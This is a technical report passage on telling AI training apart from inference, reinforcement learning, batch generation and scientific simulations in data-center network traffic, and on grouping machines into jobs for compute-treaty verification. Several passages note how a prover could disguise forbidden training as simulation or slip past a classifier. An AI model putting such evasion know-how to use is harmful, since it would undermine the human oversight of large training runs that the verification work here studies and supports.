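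The destinations change too. *An Optical KV Cache Network for Disaggregated LLM Serving* (2026) reports that some systems, including DeepSeek's, choose a decoding instance based on load at each turn of a conversation. In production telemetry from Alibaba, the least busy instance in a group changed between consecutive five-minute windows 42% of the time. A scheduler that picks the least busy instance would keep creating new pairs of communicating machines, whereas the pairs in a training ring normally stay fixed.

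Serving can also read a lot of data from storage. DeepSeek kept KV caches on disk for reuse, and 342 billion of its 608 billion input tokens that day were already in those caches. At 70 kilobytes per token, the service would have read about 24 petabytes. A training run of similar size that saved the eight-terabyte checkpoint from the earlier example every hour would write about 0.2 petabytes a day.

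### Loading a model

A serving replica has to load its weights before it can answer requests. At one byte per parameter, a model with 671 billion parameters takes up 671 gigabytes. DeepSeek's training cluster gave each node a separate 400-gigabit-per-second connection to storage. With the same connections, a four-node replica would need at least 3.4 seconds to load the model if each node loaded a quarter of the weights. Slower storage could take minutes. Loading produces a burst of traffic from storage to the nodes, or from one node to the others if the operator copies the weights from a running replica. The burst does not recur until the operator restarts the replica, adds another or changes the model.

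A training run that resumes from a checkpoint also begins with a large read. With the eight-terabyte checkpoint from the earlier example, it would load 12 times as much as the serving replica. The size of the read could therefore help tell them apart if the verifier knows the model's size. But a new fine-tuning job might load only the weights, so its first read could look the same as a serving replica's.

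### Traffic with the outside world

Fressancourt and colleagues observe that centralised training need not touch the internet at all, whereas inference for internet users always does. The traffic can be very small. Suppose a rack of 72 accelerators generates 10,000 tokens per second on each accelerator and sends every token as a two-byte number:

72 × 10,000 × 2 = 1.44 million bytes per second, or about 1.4 MB/s

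This speed is more than five times DeepSeek's average, but gradient traffic at the rate in the 16-replica example would still be about 100,000 times greater for the same number of accelerators.

Real services send more than two bytes per token. In *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* (2026), nacicankaya points out that a common streaming format wraps each token in a message of about 250 bytes, most of it labels and identifiers. On that basis, a unit of 256 accelerators running at DeepSeek's speeds would send 96 MB/s. Other kinds of content raise the total further, as these illustrative figures for the 72-accelerator rack show:

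| Content | Assumed load per accelerator | Total for the rack |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens as bare numbers | 10,000 per second, 2 bytes each | 1.4 MB/s |
| Long prompts sent as text | One 100,000-token prompt every 10 seconds, 4 bytes per token | 2.9 MB/s |
| Generated images | One 1 MB image per second | 72 MB/s |
| Tokens in a streaming format | 10,000 per second, 250 bytes each | 180 MB/s |
| Embeddings | 1,000 texts per second, 4,096 four-byte numbers each | 1.2 GB/s |

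An embedding is a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a text. Search engines use embeddings to find similar texts. An embedding can be larger than the text, so an embedding service may send more data than it receives. Long prompts increase inbound traffic less than one might expect, because text is compact and the accelerators need time to process it.

Serving across several sites breaks this pattern. *Prefill-as-a-Service* proposes doing the prefill for long prompts in one data center and the decoding in another, which sends KV caches out of the first data center. For a trillion-parameter model and 32 prefill accelerators, the researchers calculate that this traffic would average 13 gigabits per second, or about 400 megabits per second per accelerator. In the earlier DiLoCo example, each accelerator averaged only 31 megabits per second between groups. A verifier who accepted 400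 megabits per second per accelerator as normal for inference could therefore also be allowing enough outgoing traffic for low-communication training.

### Comparing the signs

| Sign | Large training run | Serving users | What can hide the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level over a day | Steady apart from faults | Follows demand | Users in many time zones |
| Timing of bursts | One step every few seconds | Irregular KV transfers and very short decoding steps | Coarse telemetry, or heavy demand that smooths the total |
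| Communicating machines | Fixed pairs, including pairs in different replicas | Mostly machines within a replica, plus changing prefill and decoding pairs | Low-communication training, or replicas that share a cache |
| Balance at each machine | Sends about as much as it receives | Prefill machines send more KV data than they receive from other accelerators | Expert exchanges, which are roughly balanced |
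| Outside traffic | Little | Continuous requests and answers | Batch jobs, or logs and downloads during training |

The daily cycle is easy to observe but can be misleading. DeepSeek's service used 278 nodes at its peak and 226.75 on average. At night the company moved some nodes to research and training, so the same machines could run both inference and training within 24 hours. The verifier would have to classify each period separately, because a single label for the day would hide the change.

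Decoding also produces regular bursts of traffic, so a test that looked only for repetition might find it in both training and inference. DeepSeek's users received 20 to 22 tokens per second, or about one every 50 milliseconds, and each decoding step includes an exchange in every expert layer. The length of the period should distinguish the two workloads, since the training step in the earlier example lasts ten seconds. The decoding period also shifts as the number of users and the length of their conversations change. One-second telemetry would average out the decoding bursts but still show the training step, so finer measurements are not always better for this purpose.

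Power measurements offer some indirect support for a difference in timing between training and inference. Vercellino and colleagues cite a study of cloud data centers in which training left only about 3% of power capacity unused at its peaks, compared with about 21% for inference. The study attributed the small margin in training to accelerators reaching their peaks together. However, power readings do not show which machines exchanged data.

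Repeated exchanges between replicas are probably the best single sign of training, because the other signs depend more on users' habits and the operator's choices. But the verifier must first work out which nodes belong to each replica, and this is harder when a decoding unit spans many nodes. A verifier who assumed that each node held a replica would mistake the expert traffic in DeepSeek's 18-node unit for communication between 18 replicas.

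### Reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, the model generates many answers to a set of problems, a program scores them, and a training step adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. The operator then copies the new weights to the replicas that generate the next answers. Zhao and colleagues describe generation speed as a critical bottleneck in this process, so a job could spend most of its time producing traffic that looks like inference serving.

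Suppose each cycle has eight minutes of generation and two of training. A classifier trained only on pure cases might label eight of those minutes "inference" and two "training" if it labels each minute separately. If the verifier goes by the majority, the whole job is classified as inference. If the classifier instead averages the traffic over an hour, the mixture may not resemble either workload it was trained on, and its output would be hard to predict.

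The share of time also understates the amount of training. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, compared with about two for generation. If the job trains once on every token it generates, training accounts for three-quarters of the arithmetic, even though it takes a fifth of the time in this example. Generation takes longer because decoding usually waits for data from memory, leaving much of the accelerator's arithmetic capacity idle. An agreement with a compute threshold would have to specify whether generation counts toward the threshold.

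The repeated copying of weights could reveal such a job, because an ordinary service loads a model once and may use it for weeks. With ten generating replicas of the 671-billion-parameter model, this job would copy 6.7 terabytes every ten minutes, an average of 11 gigabytes per second. Some operators run generation and training at the same time on separate machines. One group of machines might then look like ordinary inference and the other like ordinary training, and the weight transfers would be the main evidence that they belong to one job. If the operator trains only a LoRA adapter, the copies could shrink several hundredfold and become much harder to notice.

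### Offline batch generation

A company may also run a finished model over millions of stored documents, for instance to summarise them or to write practice problems for another model. No user is waiting, so the job can run at full load day and night. It reads prompts from storage and writes the answers back. The expert exchanges and KV transfers continue, but the daily cycle and most of the outside traffic disappear.

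A classifier that learned what inference looks like from chatbot traffic might mistake a batch generation job for training and raise a false alarm. It would do better if it gave more weight to exchanges between replicas, which batch generation, unlike training, does not need. The verifier could also add recorded examples of batch generation and reinforcement learning to the classifier's training data, or let the classifier output "uncertain" when the traffic fits none of its categories well.

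## Recognising climate, molecular and other scientific simulations

Scientific simulations can run for days or weeks at a steady load, and most repeat the same exchange between the same machines at every step. In both respects they resemble training more than a chatbot service does, so a classifier that relied on steadiness and repetition could mistake a climate model for training. But accelerators running a simulation exchange physical quantities, such as wind speeds or the positions of atoms, and have no gradients to combine. As a result, their traffic usually differs from training traffic in volume and in which machines communicate.

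### Boundary exchange

Most climate and fluid-flow models divide space into a grid of cells. At each time step, the program computes a cell's new temperature, pressure or velocity from the old values in that cell and the cells around it. Engineers split the grid into blocks, called subdomains, and give one to each accelerator. A cell at the edge of a subdomain needs values that another accelerator holds, so at every step each accelerator sends the values in its outermost layers of cells to its neighbours.

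The computing work grows with the volume of the subdomain, but the traffic grows only with its surface. Suppose the subdomain is a cube with n cells along each edge, each cell holds v values of s bytes, and each accelerator sends the outer w layers to the six neighbours that share a face with it. Then:

bytes sent per accelerator per step = 6n² × w × v × s

bytes sent ÷ bytes held = 6w/n

With n = 256, two layers, ten values per cell and eight bytes per value, an accelerator holds about 1.34 gigabytes and sends 63 megabytes per step, or 4.7% of what it holds. If a step takes 0.1 seconds, the average rate is 5 gigabits per second, about a third of the gradient traffic in the 16-replica training example. If each node holds eight subdomains arranged two by two by two, half of this traffic would cross the switches, because three of each subdomain's six neighbours are in the same node.

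The rate depends on how finely the operator divides the grid. Spreading the same model over eight times as many accelerators halves n to 128, so each accelerator sends a quarter of the bytes but does an eighth of the work. If the step time falls in proportion to the work, the average rate doubles to 10 gigabits per second. If the operator uses the extra accelerators to simulate a larger region instead, the traffic per accelerator doesn't change.

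Many atmosphere models divide the globe only horizontally, because the atmosphere is thin and because rain and radiation link all the cells in a vertical column. Each subdomain then has four main neighbours.

### Fourier transforms and global sums

Some programs use spectral methods, which represent a field, such as air pressure, as a sum of waves to make certain equations easier to solve. Fourier transforms convert between grid values and waves. Each wave extends across the whole domain, so its strength depends on every grid value, and processors must exchange data with more than just their neighbours.

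The usual approach is to transform the data along one direction at a time. If each of P accelerators holds a slab of a three-dimensional grid, it can transform the two directions that lie entirely within its slab. All the accelerators then redistribute the data so that each has complete lines in the third direction. This redistribution, called a transpose, is an all-to-all. If each accelerator holds M bytes:

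bytes sent per accelerator per transpose = (P − 1)/P × M

Suppose a grid of 1,024 points in each direction is split evenly across 64 accelerators, with one 16-byte number per point. Each accelerator holds 268 megabytes, for the same number of points as the cube in the earlier example, and sends 264 megabytes in 63 equal pieces. In a one-layer boundary exchange of the same numbers, it would send 6.3 megabytes, 42 times less.

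Programmers can also divide the grid into long columns called pencils. This takes two transposes, but in each one an accelerator exchanges data only within its row or column of eight. It therefore has 14 partners instead of 63, though it sends more data in total (about 470 megabytes).

Molecular dynamics programs combine both patterns. They calculate the force on every atom, move the atoms forward by one or two femtoseconds (10⁻¹⁵ seconds each), and repeat. Short-range forces require data only about nearby atoms, which accelerators can get by boundary exchange. Electrical forces reach much further. Particle-mesh Ewald, a common method, spreads the atoms' charges over a grid and uses Fourier transforms to calculate the long-range part. These grids are often small. With 128 points in each direction and eight bytes per point, each of 64 accelerators holds only 262 kilobytes and sends pieces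 of about four kilobytes. Network delay therefore limits such a job more than bandwidth does, and the job may produce little traffic.

Most simulations also need occasional global sums, for example to check that total energy stays constant or that an equation solver has converged. They compute these sums with the same all-reduce operation that training uses to combine gradients, but on one or a few numbers, often eight bytes. In the 16-replica example, each accelerator sends 19.7 gigabytes per gradient all-reduce, so a verifier who can estimate the size of an all-reduce should rarely confuse the two kinds.

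### The flow matrices side by side

The diagrams below show which of eight machines send data to which others. Each row is a sender, each column is a receiver, and an x marks traffic. The boundary exchange diagram is for a grid cut into eight slices along one direction.

```
Boundary      Ring          Fourier       Expert exchange,
exchange      all-reduce    transpose     two groups of four

.x......      .x......      .xxxxxxx      .xxx....
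x.x.....      ..x.....      x.xxxxxx      x.xx....
.x.x....      ...x....      xx.xxxxx      xx.x....
..x.x...      ....x...      xxx.xxxx      xxx.....
...x.x..      .....x..      xxxx.xxx      .....xxx
....x.x.      ......x.      xxxxx.xx      ....x.xx
.....x.x      .......x      xxxxxx.x      ....xx.x
......x.      x.......      xxxxxxx.      ....xxx.
```

Boundary exchange between neighbouring subdomains produces bands parallel to the diagonal of the communication matrix. If 512 accelerators each hold one cubic subdomain in an eight-by-eight-by-eight grid, numbered in order, the bands lie 1, 8 and 64 places from the diagonal. Whalen, Peisert and Bishop (2012), in *Multiclass Classification of Distributed Memory Parallel Computations*, show this banding in fvCAM, an atmosphere model, running on 64 processors. Their two matrices for NAMD, a molecular dynamics program, differ because the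 program was simulating different arrangements of molecules. A verifier therefore can't rely on a single reference matrix for each program.

Some of these shapes also appear in training. Pipeline parallelism sends activations one way along a chain of machines and gradients back, which produces exactly the matrix shown for boundary exchange. A ring all-reduce differs because it sends data only one way, but a communication library can remove that difference by running rings in both directions. A Fourier transform on pencils produces blocks for one transpose and evenly spaced stripes for the other. Training with several replicas, each containing a group of experts, also produces blocks, with a sparser set of stripes where replicas combine gradients.

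The order of the rows matters too. If the verifier sorts machines by network address and the scheduler has scattered the job, bands can turn into what looks like random dots. Counting each machine's partners avoids this problem. The byte counts help further, as the worked examples show:

| Traffic | Partners each accelerator sends to | Sent per accelerator | Variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary exchange, cubic subdomains | Up to 6 | 63 MB every 0.1 s | Little on a fixed grid |
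| Fourier transpose, slabs | 63 | 264 MB per transpose | None between pairs |
| Global sum | A few | Often tens of bytes | None |
| Gradient all-reduce, 16 replicas | 1 | 19.7 GB every 10 s | None |
| Expert exchange in training | Potentially the whole group | 270 GB every 10 s | Depends on the tokens |

### Time steps and training steps

Almost any simulation has a regular period, so periodicity alone does not distinguish simulations from training. The length of the period helps somewhat, since many simulations take several steps per second and a large training run may take several seconds per step. But small training jobs can have short steps, and simulations can have longer cycles as well as the basic one. Many climate models, for example, recalculate radiation less often than they update the winds, and most write results to storage at regular intervals.

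Volume per period distinguishes simulation from training better than the average rate does. Over ten seconds, the grid model in the example sends 6.3 gigabytes per accelerator, about a third as much as the training run. A spectral code could send more than the training run, since six of the transposes above every half second come to about 25 gigabits per second per accelerator, compared with 15.7 for the gradients. But over the ten seconds, the grid model sends its data in a hundred small exchanges, while the training run makes one large exchange. The verifier can't see this difference if its telemetry is too coarse to separate the exchanges.

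Accelerators running a simulation can also send unequal amounts of data during boundary exchange, whereas every member of a gradient ring sends the same amount. In a box with real edges, a corner subdomain has three neighbours and an interior one has six, so the corner accelerator sends half as much as an interior one. This difference is less useful for recognising models that wrap around the globe.

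### Fourier transposes and expert routing

Fourier transposes and expert exchanges are harder to separate because both use all-to-all communication. On a regular grid, a transpose sends equal pieces to every partner each time. Expert traffic varies with the tokens, but Li and colleagues found that it evened out during training, so a verifier who tested only for evenness might misclassify a well-balanced model as a Fourier code. Both also tend to come in matching pairs, because tokens go to their experts and return, and a program that applies a Fourier transform usually applies the inverse later.

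The gradient exchange between replicas is probably a safer sign of training, because a spectral simulation has no comparable all-reduce. But low-communication training would make this exchange rare, and a prover trying to hide a mixture-of-experts run might reasonably declare it as a spectral simulation.

### Identifying programs from their messages

Supercomputer operators have reason to identify programs because they give researchers computing time for a stated purpose, and a user might run something else, such as password cracking. Program names are weak evidence because anyone can change them. Researchers linked to Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory therefore studied logs of calls to the Message Passing Interface (MPI), the standard way for scientific programs to exchange messages. These logs come from inside the running program and record each call's type, sender, receiver (if any),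 size and number of repeats.

Peisert (2010), in *Fingerprinting Communication and Computation on HPC Machines*, trained classifiers on ten runs, nine of them on 64 processors, and tested them on runs with 256 processors. Classifying each processor separately mostly failed. Classifying whole runs by summary figures, such as the average number of communication partners per processor, worked much better. Two of the four methods identified eight of the nine test runs whose programs had a training example. The test was very small, especially since three of those nine runs were the same program with different settings. It is still relevant to treaty verification, because a verifier would probably also have to learn from small runs and recognise much larger ones.

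In *Network-Theoretic Classification of Parallel Computation Patterns* (2012), Whalen, Engle and colleagues tested whether they could tell if two runs came from the same program. They used 328 logs from 19 programs and left out Monte Carlo programs, which repeat a calculation with random numbers and barely communicate. In some of their methods, they looked for motifs, small patterns of connections among three or four processors that occur more often than chance would predict.

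| What they compared | Same program recognised | Different programs wrongly matched | In flow records? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact shape of the communication graph, with MPI call names marked | 26.6% | 0.0% | No |
| Three-processor motifs | 56.9% | 8.3% | Yes |
| Four-processor motifs | 77.6% | 2.2% | Yes |
| Four-processor motifs, with group and one-to-one calls marked | 79.0% | 2.3% | Only by inference |
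| Mix of MPI call names on each processor | 92.3% | 0.5% | No |

The best method thus relied on information that network telemetry lacks. The researchers missed more than a fifth of the true matches when they used only which processors communicated with which. Finding the four-processor motifs also took days, and the researchers had to exclude some of the larger graphs. They point out that many programs communicate all-to-all at some stage, which defeats methods based on the graph's shape alone. A verifier could reduce this problem by using short time windows, so that an all-to-all phase doesn't fill in the matrix for the whole run.

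The largest Berkeley study, which included the fvCAM matrix, used 1,681 logs from 29 codes. Whalen and colleagues tested three classifiers, which had F1 scores of 80.7%, 88.1% and 88.3%. The F1 score combines the share of true cases found with the share of positive results that are correct. These scores are for individual MPI calls, not whole jobs. Calls from one run could appear in both the training and the test data, which may have made the task easier.

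Most errors involved programs with similar mathematics or a shared library, such as the Fourier-transform library FFTW. The best classifier scored 95.7% on the atmosphere model fvCAM, but only 72.8% and 78.3% on two materials-science codes that use spectral methods. A treaty verifier would not need to tell those two codes apart. The researchers expect classifiers to be better at identifying the type of mathematics than the exact program, but they did not measure this.

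Later researchers used data closer to what a network provides. In *An Execution Fingerprint Dictionary for HPC Application Recognition*, Jakobsche, Lachiche and colleagues (2021) averaged a single counter on each node over one minute, rounded the result and looked it up in a table of earlier runs. For 11 benchmark programs, three network-card counters gave F-scores of 0.95 to 0.96, while the best memory counters scored 1.0. The test runs used programs and input sizes already in the table. In separate tests with a memory counter, unfamiliar inputs and programs were harder to classify correctly. Real users bring new inputs all the time, so 0.95 is probably too optimistic for a working data center.

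*Accurate Classification for HPC Applications Concerning Traffic Matrix Visual Patterns* (De Castro, Trois and colleagues, 2020) uses the data most similar to a verifier's flow matrix. Its system, TReco, treats the traffic matrix as an image and uses the image's visual features to classify the program, whatever the number of nodes. *Machine Learning Algorithms for Active Monitoring of High Performance Computing* (2020) reports over 90% accuracy for three engineering and mathematics codes on two cloud nodes. That test combined network activity with processor and disk use, so it doesn't show how much the network data contributed.

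### What carries over to accelerator clusters

The link between a program's mathematics and its communication pattern should carry over, because it comes from how engineers divide the problem. The error rates from the Berkeley tests do not carry over, because those tests included only scientific codes and so did not measure how often a simulation is mistaken for AI training. Telling a climate model from a language model may well be easier than telling two materials-science codes apart, but that needs to be tested separately.

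The Berkeley logs covered every processor, whereas telemetry from switches outside an eight-accelerator node omits the traffic inside it. A cubic arrangement of subdomains therefore appears as a coarser grid of nodes, and a small simulation may not appear at all. However, flow records include start times. Whalen and colleagues could not use the order of calls in their 19-code study because recording it would have slowed the production machines too much. Timing may therefore make up for some of the missing call names.

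Differences in communication software can also mislead a classifier. Scientific programs often communicate through MPI, while AI training programs on Nvidia hardware usually use Nvidia's library. The two may open different numbers of connections or split messages into pieces of different sizes. A classifier could achieve high accuracy by learning these differences, and a prover could then defeat it by changing a library or a setting. Adding AI jobs that use MPI and simulations that use Nvidia's library to the test data would help expose this weakness.

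Peisert expected that disguising one program as another would slow it down, perhaps by an order of magnitude or more, but he did not test this. A state with a strong reason to train a forbidden model might accept that slowdown, even if a supercomputer user with a fixed time allowance might not.

### Which AI tests included simulations

Most of the tests on AI workloads described so far included no scientific simulations. Li and colleagues and Jiang and colleagues studied training, and Xu and colleagues studied inference, so their results don't measure how often climate models would cause false alarms.

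*The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2022) describes a widely available dataset from a cluster at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. All 3,430 labelled jobs in it are neural networks. One classifier identified which of 26 neural network designs was running with 93% accuracy. It used a minute of data on each accelerator's activity, memory, temperature and power, but no measurements from the cluster's network. Tang and colleagues planned to add scientific applications later.

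*NVBleed* (2025), a security study, used traffic on the links inside a server to identify which of 18 programs was running. Eight were molecular-dynamics benchmarks and ten were small neural networks in training. The best F1 scores ranged from 85% to 98%, depending on the machine and the number of accelerators. This is encouraging, but the scores measure how well individual programs were recognised, not how well simulation was separated from training. The jobs also ran on at most eight older accelerators, and a verifier at the switches would not see the links inside a server.

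### Machine-learned weather and molecular models

Some weather forecasters now train neural networks on past weather, often on the same machines that run conventional models. When each accelerator holds a complete copy of the network, the traffic looks like that of any other data-parallel training job. For example, with a billion parameters, two-byte gradients and 64 accelerators, each accelerator sends about 3.9 gigabytes per training step.

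The traffic is harder to classify if the weather maps are too detailed for one accelerator's memory. Engineers can then split each map across accelerators, which exchange boundary values within the neural network's layers much as they would in a conventional weather model. Some neural networks, such as Nvidia's FourCastNet, also use Fourier transforms, so splitting their maps can add transposes. The flow matrix could therefore contain bands, blocks and a gradient ring at once. The accelerators still share the same weights and have to combine their gradients, so a large all-reduce in every step should reveal the training.

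A verifier should label such a job as training and then use its size to show that it is permitted. If the neural network divides the globe into 65,000 patches and trains on two million maps, the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per patch gives about 8 × 10^20 operations, less than a thousandth of the draft treaty's 10^24 limit. Labelling the job "simulation" would avoid a false alarm, but it would also train the classifier to accept large gradient exchanges as a feature of simulations, which would help a prover disguise a forbidden run as weather research.

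Molecular research has similar cases. The MIT data include 72 jobs that train SchNet or DimeNet, neural networks that predict the properties of molecules. Once trained, a model of this kind can replace the force calculation in a molecular dynamics program. The program then runs the model with fixed weights at every time step, so its traffic should still look like a simulation's, even though the accelerators are doing inference.

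Many projects combine simulation, inference and training. Alnasir (2026), in *Twelve quick tips for designing AI-driven HPC workflows*, describes protein-design projects in which a model proposes new variants, a quick screening ranks them, molecular dynamics tests the best ones, and the results help to retrain the model. A declaration of "protein design" could therefore truthfully cover all three workloads. Alnasir advises running the phases as separate jobs with their own hardware requests, which would let a verifier check each phase against its own expected traffic. But intermediate results can decide which task runs next, so the operator may be unable to declare the schedule in advance. A one-class check trained during weeks of simulation could then flag the first retraining run as anomalous even though it was permitted.

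## Grouping machines into jobs from flow matrices and communication graphs

To check each phase of a protein-design project against its expected traffic, a verifier must know which machines ran that phase. Nearly every sign of training described so far also requires knowing which machines ran the job. The number of replicas, each accelerator's communication partners and the bytes sent per step are properties of a job, but a data center's flow matrix contains many jobs at once. Peisert's classifiers likewise did much better on whole runs than on single processors.

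Grouping errors can also make permitted training look prohibited, or the reverse. Suppose 16 research teams each train a small, permitted model on 128 accelerators. If the verifier merges their jobs, it sees one training run on 2,048 accelerators and raises a false alarm. It could also miss a single run of that size by splitting it into 16 jobs, each of which may look small enough to permit.

The operator's records may not show which machines belong to the same job. On the commercial training platform that Jiang and colleagues describe, the provider knows which machines each customer rents, but not how many jobs the customer runs on them or which machines each job uses. A treaty verifier could ask the prover for a list of jobs, but would then have to check the list.

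### From flows to jobs

LLMPrism, which Jiang and colleagues built to diagnose slow training jobs, identifies the jobs from about a minute of flow records. It assumes that accelerators in different training jobs do not exchange data.

The program first puts each accelerator in its own group, then goes through the flow records and merges the sender's group with the receiver's whenever they differ. It stores the groups in a disjoint-set structure, which makes lookups and merges fast. A single flow of any size is enough to join two groups. The final groups are the connected components of the communication graph, meaning sets of machines connected by some chain of links.

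These groups are usually only parts of jobs. Tensor-parallel traffic stays inside a server, so the switches have no record that the accelerators in one server work together. In the second step, the program lists the servers that each group occupies and merges groups whose lists are identical (a Jaccard similarity of exactly 1).

A toy cluster of four servers, A to D, with two accelerators each, illustrates both steps. One job trains a model on servers A and B, and another uses C and D. Within each job, the two accelerators in a server share every layer, and each exchanges gradients with its counterpart in the other server. The switches record flows between A1 and B1, A2 and B2, C1 and D1, and C2 and D2.

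| Group after the first step | Servers it occupies | Job after the second step |
|---|---|---|
| A1, B1 | A, B | Job 1 |
| A2, B2 | A, B | Job 1 |
| C1, D1 | C, D | Job 2 |
| C2, D2 | C, D | Job 2 |

The 16-replica training example works the same way on 256 nodes. If each accelerator's partners hold the same position in their own nodes, the first step produces eight groups of 256 accelerators, each with one accelerator from every node. All eight groups have the same server list, so the second step merges them into one job of 2,048 accelerators.

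Zabreyko and colleagues describe training jobs in shared clusters as occupying one or more whole servers. If that always held, the verifier could link servers and skip the second step. LLMPrism's method can separate some jobs that share a server. Suppose one job uses A1 and B1, and another uses B2 and C2. Their server lists have one server in common out of three, so LLMPrism keeps the jobs apart, whereas linking servers would merge them. But if both jobs used exactly servers A and B, LLMPrism would merge them too.

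Some operators rent out parts of servers. Alibaba Cloud's training service runs jobs in containers, which are isolated software environments that can share a server. *SkeletonHunter* (Liu, Qian and colleagues, 2025) reports that about 83% of these containers had eight network cards, normally one per accelerator. Most of the others had four or fewer, so some could have shared a server with another customer's job.

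### Training steps and parallelism within a job

LLMPrism next divides each job's traffic into training steps. For every pair of accelerators that communicate, it calculates the intervals between successive flows. Flows in the same step follow one another closely, and a longer pause separates one step from the next. A method called Bayesian online change-point detection finds these pauses. It tracks a run length, the number of flows since the last change:

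rₜ = 0 if a change occurs at flow t

rₜ = rₜ₋₁ + 1 otherwise

After each flow, the method uses the intervals so far to update the probability of a change. LLMPrism starts a new step when that probability exceeds 0.95. In the 16-replica example, the intervals might be about 20 milliseconds within a gradient exchange, followed by a 9.6-second pause. A fixed cut-off of one second would find that pause just as well, but the verifier would have to choose the cut-off before knowing the step length.

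LLMPrism then classifies each pair as pipeline-parallel or data-parallel. Pipeline partners exchange messages of the same size for every micro-batch. Data-parallel partners exchange gradients, which are much larger and usually travel as several flows of different sizes. LLMPrism counts the distinct flow sizes in each step and takes the most common count over all the steps. If that count is 1, it labels the pair pipeline-parallel, and otherwise it labels the pair data-parallel. Using the most common count limits the effect of lost or retransmitted packets, so a pair with counts of 1, 1, 2 and 1 is still labeled pipeline-parallel.

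LLMPrism's last correction relies on transitivity. If accelerator X combines gradients with Y, and Y with Z, then all three hold the same part of the model, so X and Z can't be pipeline neighbours, which hold different layers. LLMPrism builds a graph of the data-parallel pairs, finds its connected components and relabels any pipeline pair inside a component as data-parallel.

The correction works because the program did not label any pipeline pairs as data-parallel. Jiang and colleagues found only the opposite error, in which some data-parallel pairs initially received the pipeline label. In the 16-replica example, 16 pipeline links connect the accelerators that hold one part of the model to those that hold the next. If the program mislabelled one of these links as data-parallel, it would join the two groups and relabel the other 15 links as well.

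Finally, LLMPrism reconstructs a timeline for each accelerator. It applies change-point detection only to the data-parallel flows and treats the end of each burst as the end of a training step. The stretches without communication approximate the time spent computing.

### Tests on a training platform

Jiang and colleagues tested the grouping on an internal cluster with 2,880 GPUs. LLMPrism found 19 training jobs from one minute of flows, and the teams that owned the jobs helped confirm by hand that the result was right. This is good evidence that the method works on ordinary training jobs, but the sample is small. A method that got 15% of jobs wrong would still get all 19 right about 5% of the time, assuming the jobs are independent.

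The parallelism labels were tested on five jobs with known configurations, each using 1,024 GPUs. The models included members of the Llama family, and the jobs used various training optimisations, including a form of sharding. Without the transitivity correction, 96.00% of pairs had the right label after one minute of flows and 99.61% after ten minutes. With the correction, the figure was 100% for every window length.

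The timeline test used a single job, again on 1,024 GPUs. The researchers compared the reconstruction with logs and a software profiler running inside the job. The error stayed within 0.3%, or at most 0.03 seconds for a ten-second training step.

All these tests took place on a platform that hosted only training jobs, so although they show that a verifier can recover the boundaries and structure of those jobs from flow records, they don't show that it can tell training from other work. LLMPrism has no label for "not training". On a climate model, it would probably label the messages between neighbouring subdomains as pipeline traffic, because their size is constant. It would probably label the varying expert exchanges of an inference service as data-parallel traffic, which would mislead a verifier looking for gradient traffic. A mixture-of-experts training run with experts on different nodes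 would pose a similar problem, because it produces three kinds of traffic and LLMPrism has only two labels.

### Grouping machines that behave alike

SkeletonHunter finds groups without observing which accelerators exchange data. Liu and colleagues built it to locate network faults by sending test messages only along the paths that training uses. The platform already identifies each job's containers, so the system doesn't have to find job boundaries, but it does have to infer the parallelism within each job, which customers do not disclose.

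SkeletonHunter analyzes how much data each network card sends and receives every second. Cards at the same position in different replicas carry the same bursts at the same times, because the replicas do identical work on different examples. SkeletonHunter uses a short-time Fourier transform to measure which frequencies are present in successive stretches of each card's traffic, then clusters cards with similar results. The clusters should be as equal in size as possible, their size must divide the total number of cards, and no two cards in a cluster may come from the same server. Earlier pipeline stages send the same pattern sooner, so the delays between bursts show the order of the stages.

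In six months of use, SkeletonHunter detected network failures with 98.2% precision (the share of its reports that were real failures) and 99.3% recall (the share of real failures it reported). These figures do not measure how often it grouped the cards correctly. Liu and colleagues expect the grouping to be less accurate when customers are debugging or use unfamiliar forms of parallelism. The method could still give a verifier a useful second check, because it needs only a byte counter for each card, not complete flow records.

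Cloud companies have also grouped ordinary virtual machines by their traffic. *Prism* (Liu, Jiang et al.) studied 3,062 machines performing 397 functions inside Huawei Cloud. Half of the machine pairs with the same function had destination lists with a Jaccard similarity above 0.8, while more than three-quarters of the pairs with different functions had no destination in common. Prism first groups machines by destination, then divides the groups by their use of processors, memory and other resources. *CloudCluster* (Panda, Amjad et al., 2022) starts from the flow matrix and applies hierarchical clustering, which repeatedly merges the most similar groups.

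Both teams reported error measures that suit a verifier. Homogeneity is high when each cluster contains members of only one true group, so it falls when two jobs are fused. Completeness is high when each true group ends up in a single cluster, so it falls when a job is split. CloudCluster achieved over 92% on both, and Prism scored about 0.95 on the v-measure, the harmonic mean of the two. A verifier would do better to report them separately, because fused jobs tend to cause false alarms, while split jobs tend to hide violations.

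However, these cloud systems find machines with the same role, which need not belong to the same job. Two inference servers run by different companies may behave almost identically but never communicate. Finding roles is an old problem in office networks, where *Role Classification of Hosts Within Enterprise Networks* proposed grouping computers by their connections while allowing for changes over time. More recently, *Securing Public Cloud Networks with Efficient Role-based Micro-Segmentation* (Mani, Hsieh and colleagues, 2025) combined communication patterns with expert knowledge to infer roles from public cloud flow logs. For a verifier, such methods may be most useful for finding the storage servers, schedulers and load balancers that connect otherwise separate jobs.

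### Community detection

One stray flow can fuse two jobs in LLMPrism's first step. Community-detection methods are less brittle, because they look for groups that exchange much more traffic internally than with the rest of the network. Many of them try to maximise a score called modularity:

Q = Σ [W_c/W − (D_c/2W)²]

The sum runs over all clusters. W is the total traffic, W_c is the traffic between members of cluster c, and D_c is the sum of its members' individual traffic totals. The first term is the share of traffic that stays inside the cluster. The second is the share expected to stay inside if the same machines sent the same amounts to random partners.

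Modularity rewards dense groups, whereas a gradient ring is very sparse. Take a ring of 16 accelerators with equal traffic on each link and no other job in the network. Treating the whole ring as one cluster gives Q = 1 − 1 = 0. Cutting it into four arcs of four accelerators keeps 12 of the 16 links inside clusters and gives:

Q = 12/16 − 4 × (1/4)² = 0.5

Maximising modularity would therefore split a single job into four. If the network contains 20 such rings, the score is highest when each ring stays whole. When all links are equal, cutting a ring of n accelerators in half raises the score if n² is more than four times the number of links in the entire network. Large jobs that dominate the data center's traffic are therefore the most likely to be split, and these are the jobs a verifier most needs to see whole. Many community-detection programs have a setting that favours larger groups,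 which a verifier could adjust on a cluster whose jobs are known.

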